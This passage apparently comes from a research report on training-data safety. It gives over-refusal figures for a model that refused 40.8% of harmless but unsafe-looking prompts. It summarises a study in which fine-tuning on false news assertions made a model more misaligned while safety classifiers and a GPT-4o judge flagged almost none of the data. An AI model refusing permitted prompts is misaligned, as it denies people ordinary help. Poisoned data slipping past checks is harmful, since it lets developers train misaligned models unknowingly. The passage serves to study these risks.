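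A model trained on 465 pairs with these labels refused 40.8% of harmless prompts that looked unsafe, about 3 points less than a model trained on the same pairs with labels from an earlier version of the method. The two models showed no detectable difference on toxic prompts. The rules always give the same verdict for the same answers, but the language model can still misread a prompt. The label will then be wrong, though the reason will be clearly documented.

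Some harmful datasets could pass all of these checks. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on false versions of 12 recent news events. For each event, one dataset simply asserted the false version, while another described a world in which it was true. Training on the simple assertions made the model more misaligned for 11 of the 12 events. A safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any of these datasets, and a GPT-4o judge flagged at most 1.2%, although both flagged most examples of openly harmful advice.

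Both kinds of false dataset scored higher on the persona vectors for hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness than matching data about the true events. But the two kinds scored about the same, so this didn't show which would do more harm. Among the models trained on simple assertions, misalignment was closely correlated with how strongly the model still represented the true version after training (0.96 on one set of questions). Developers can't measure this before they train the model.
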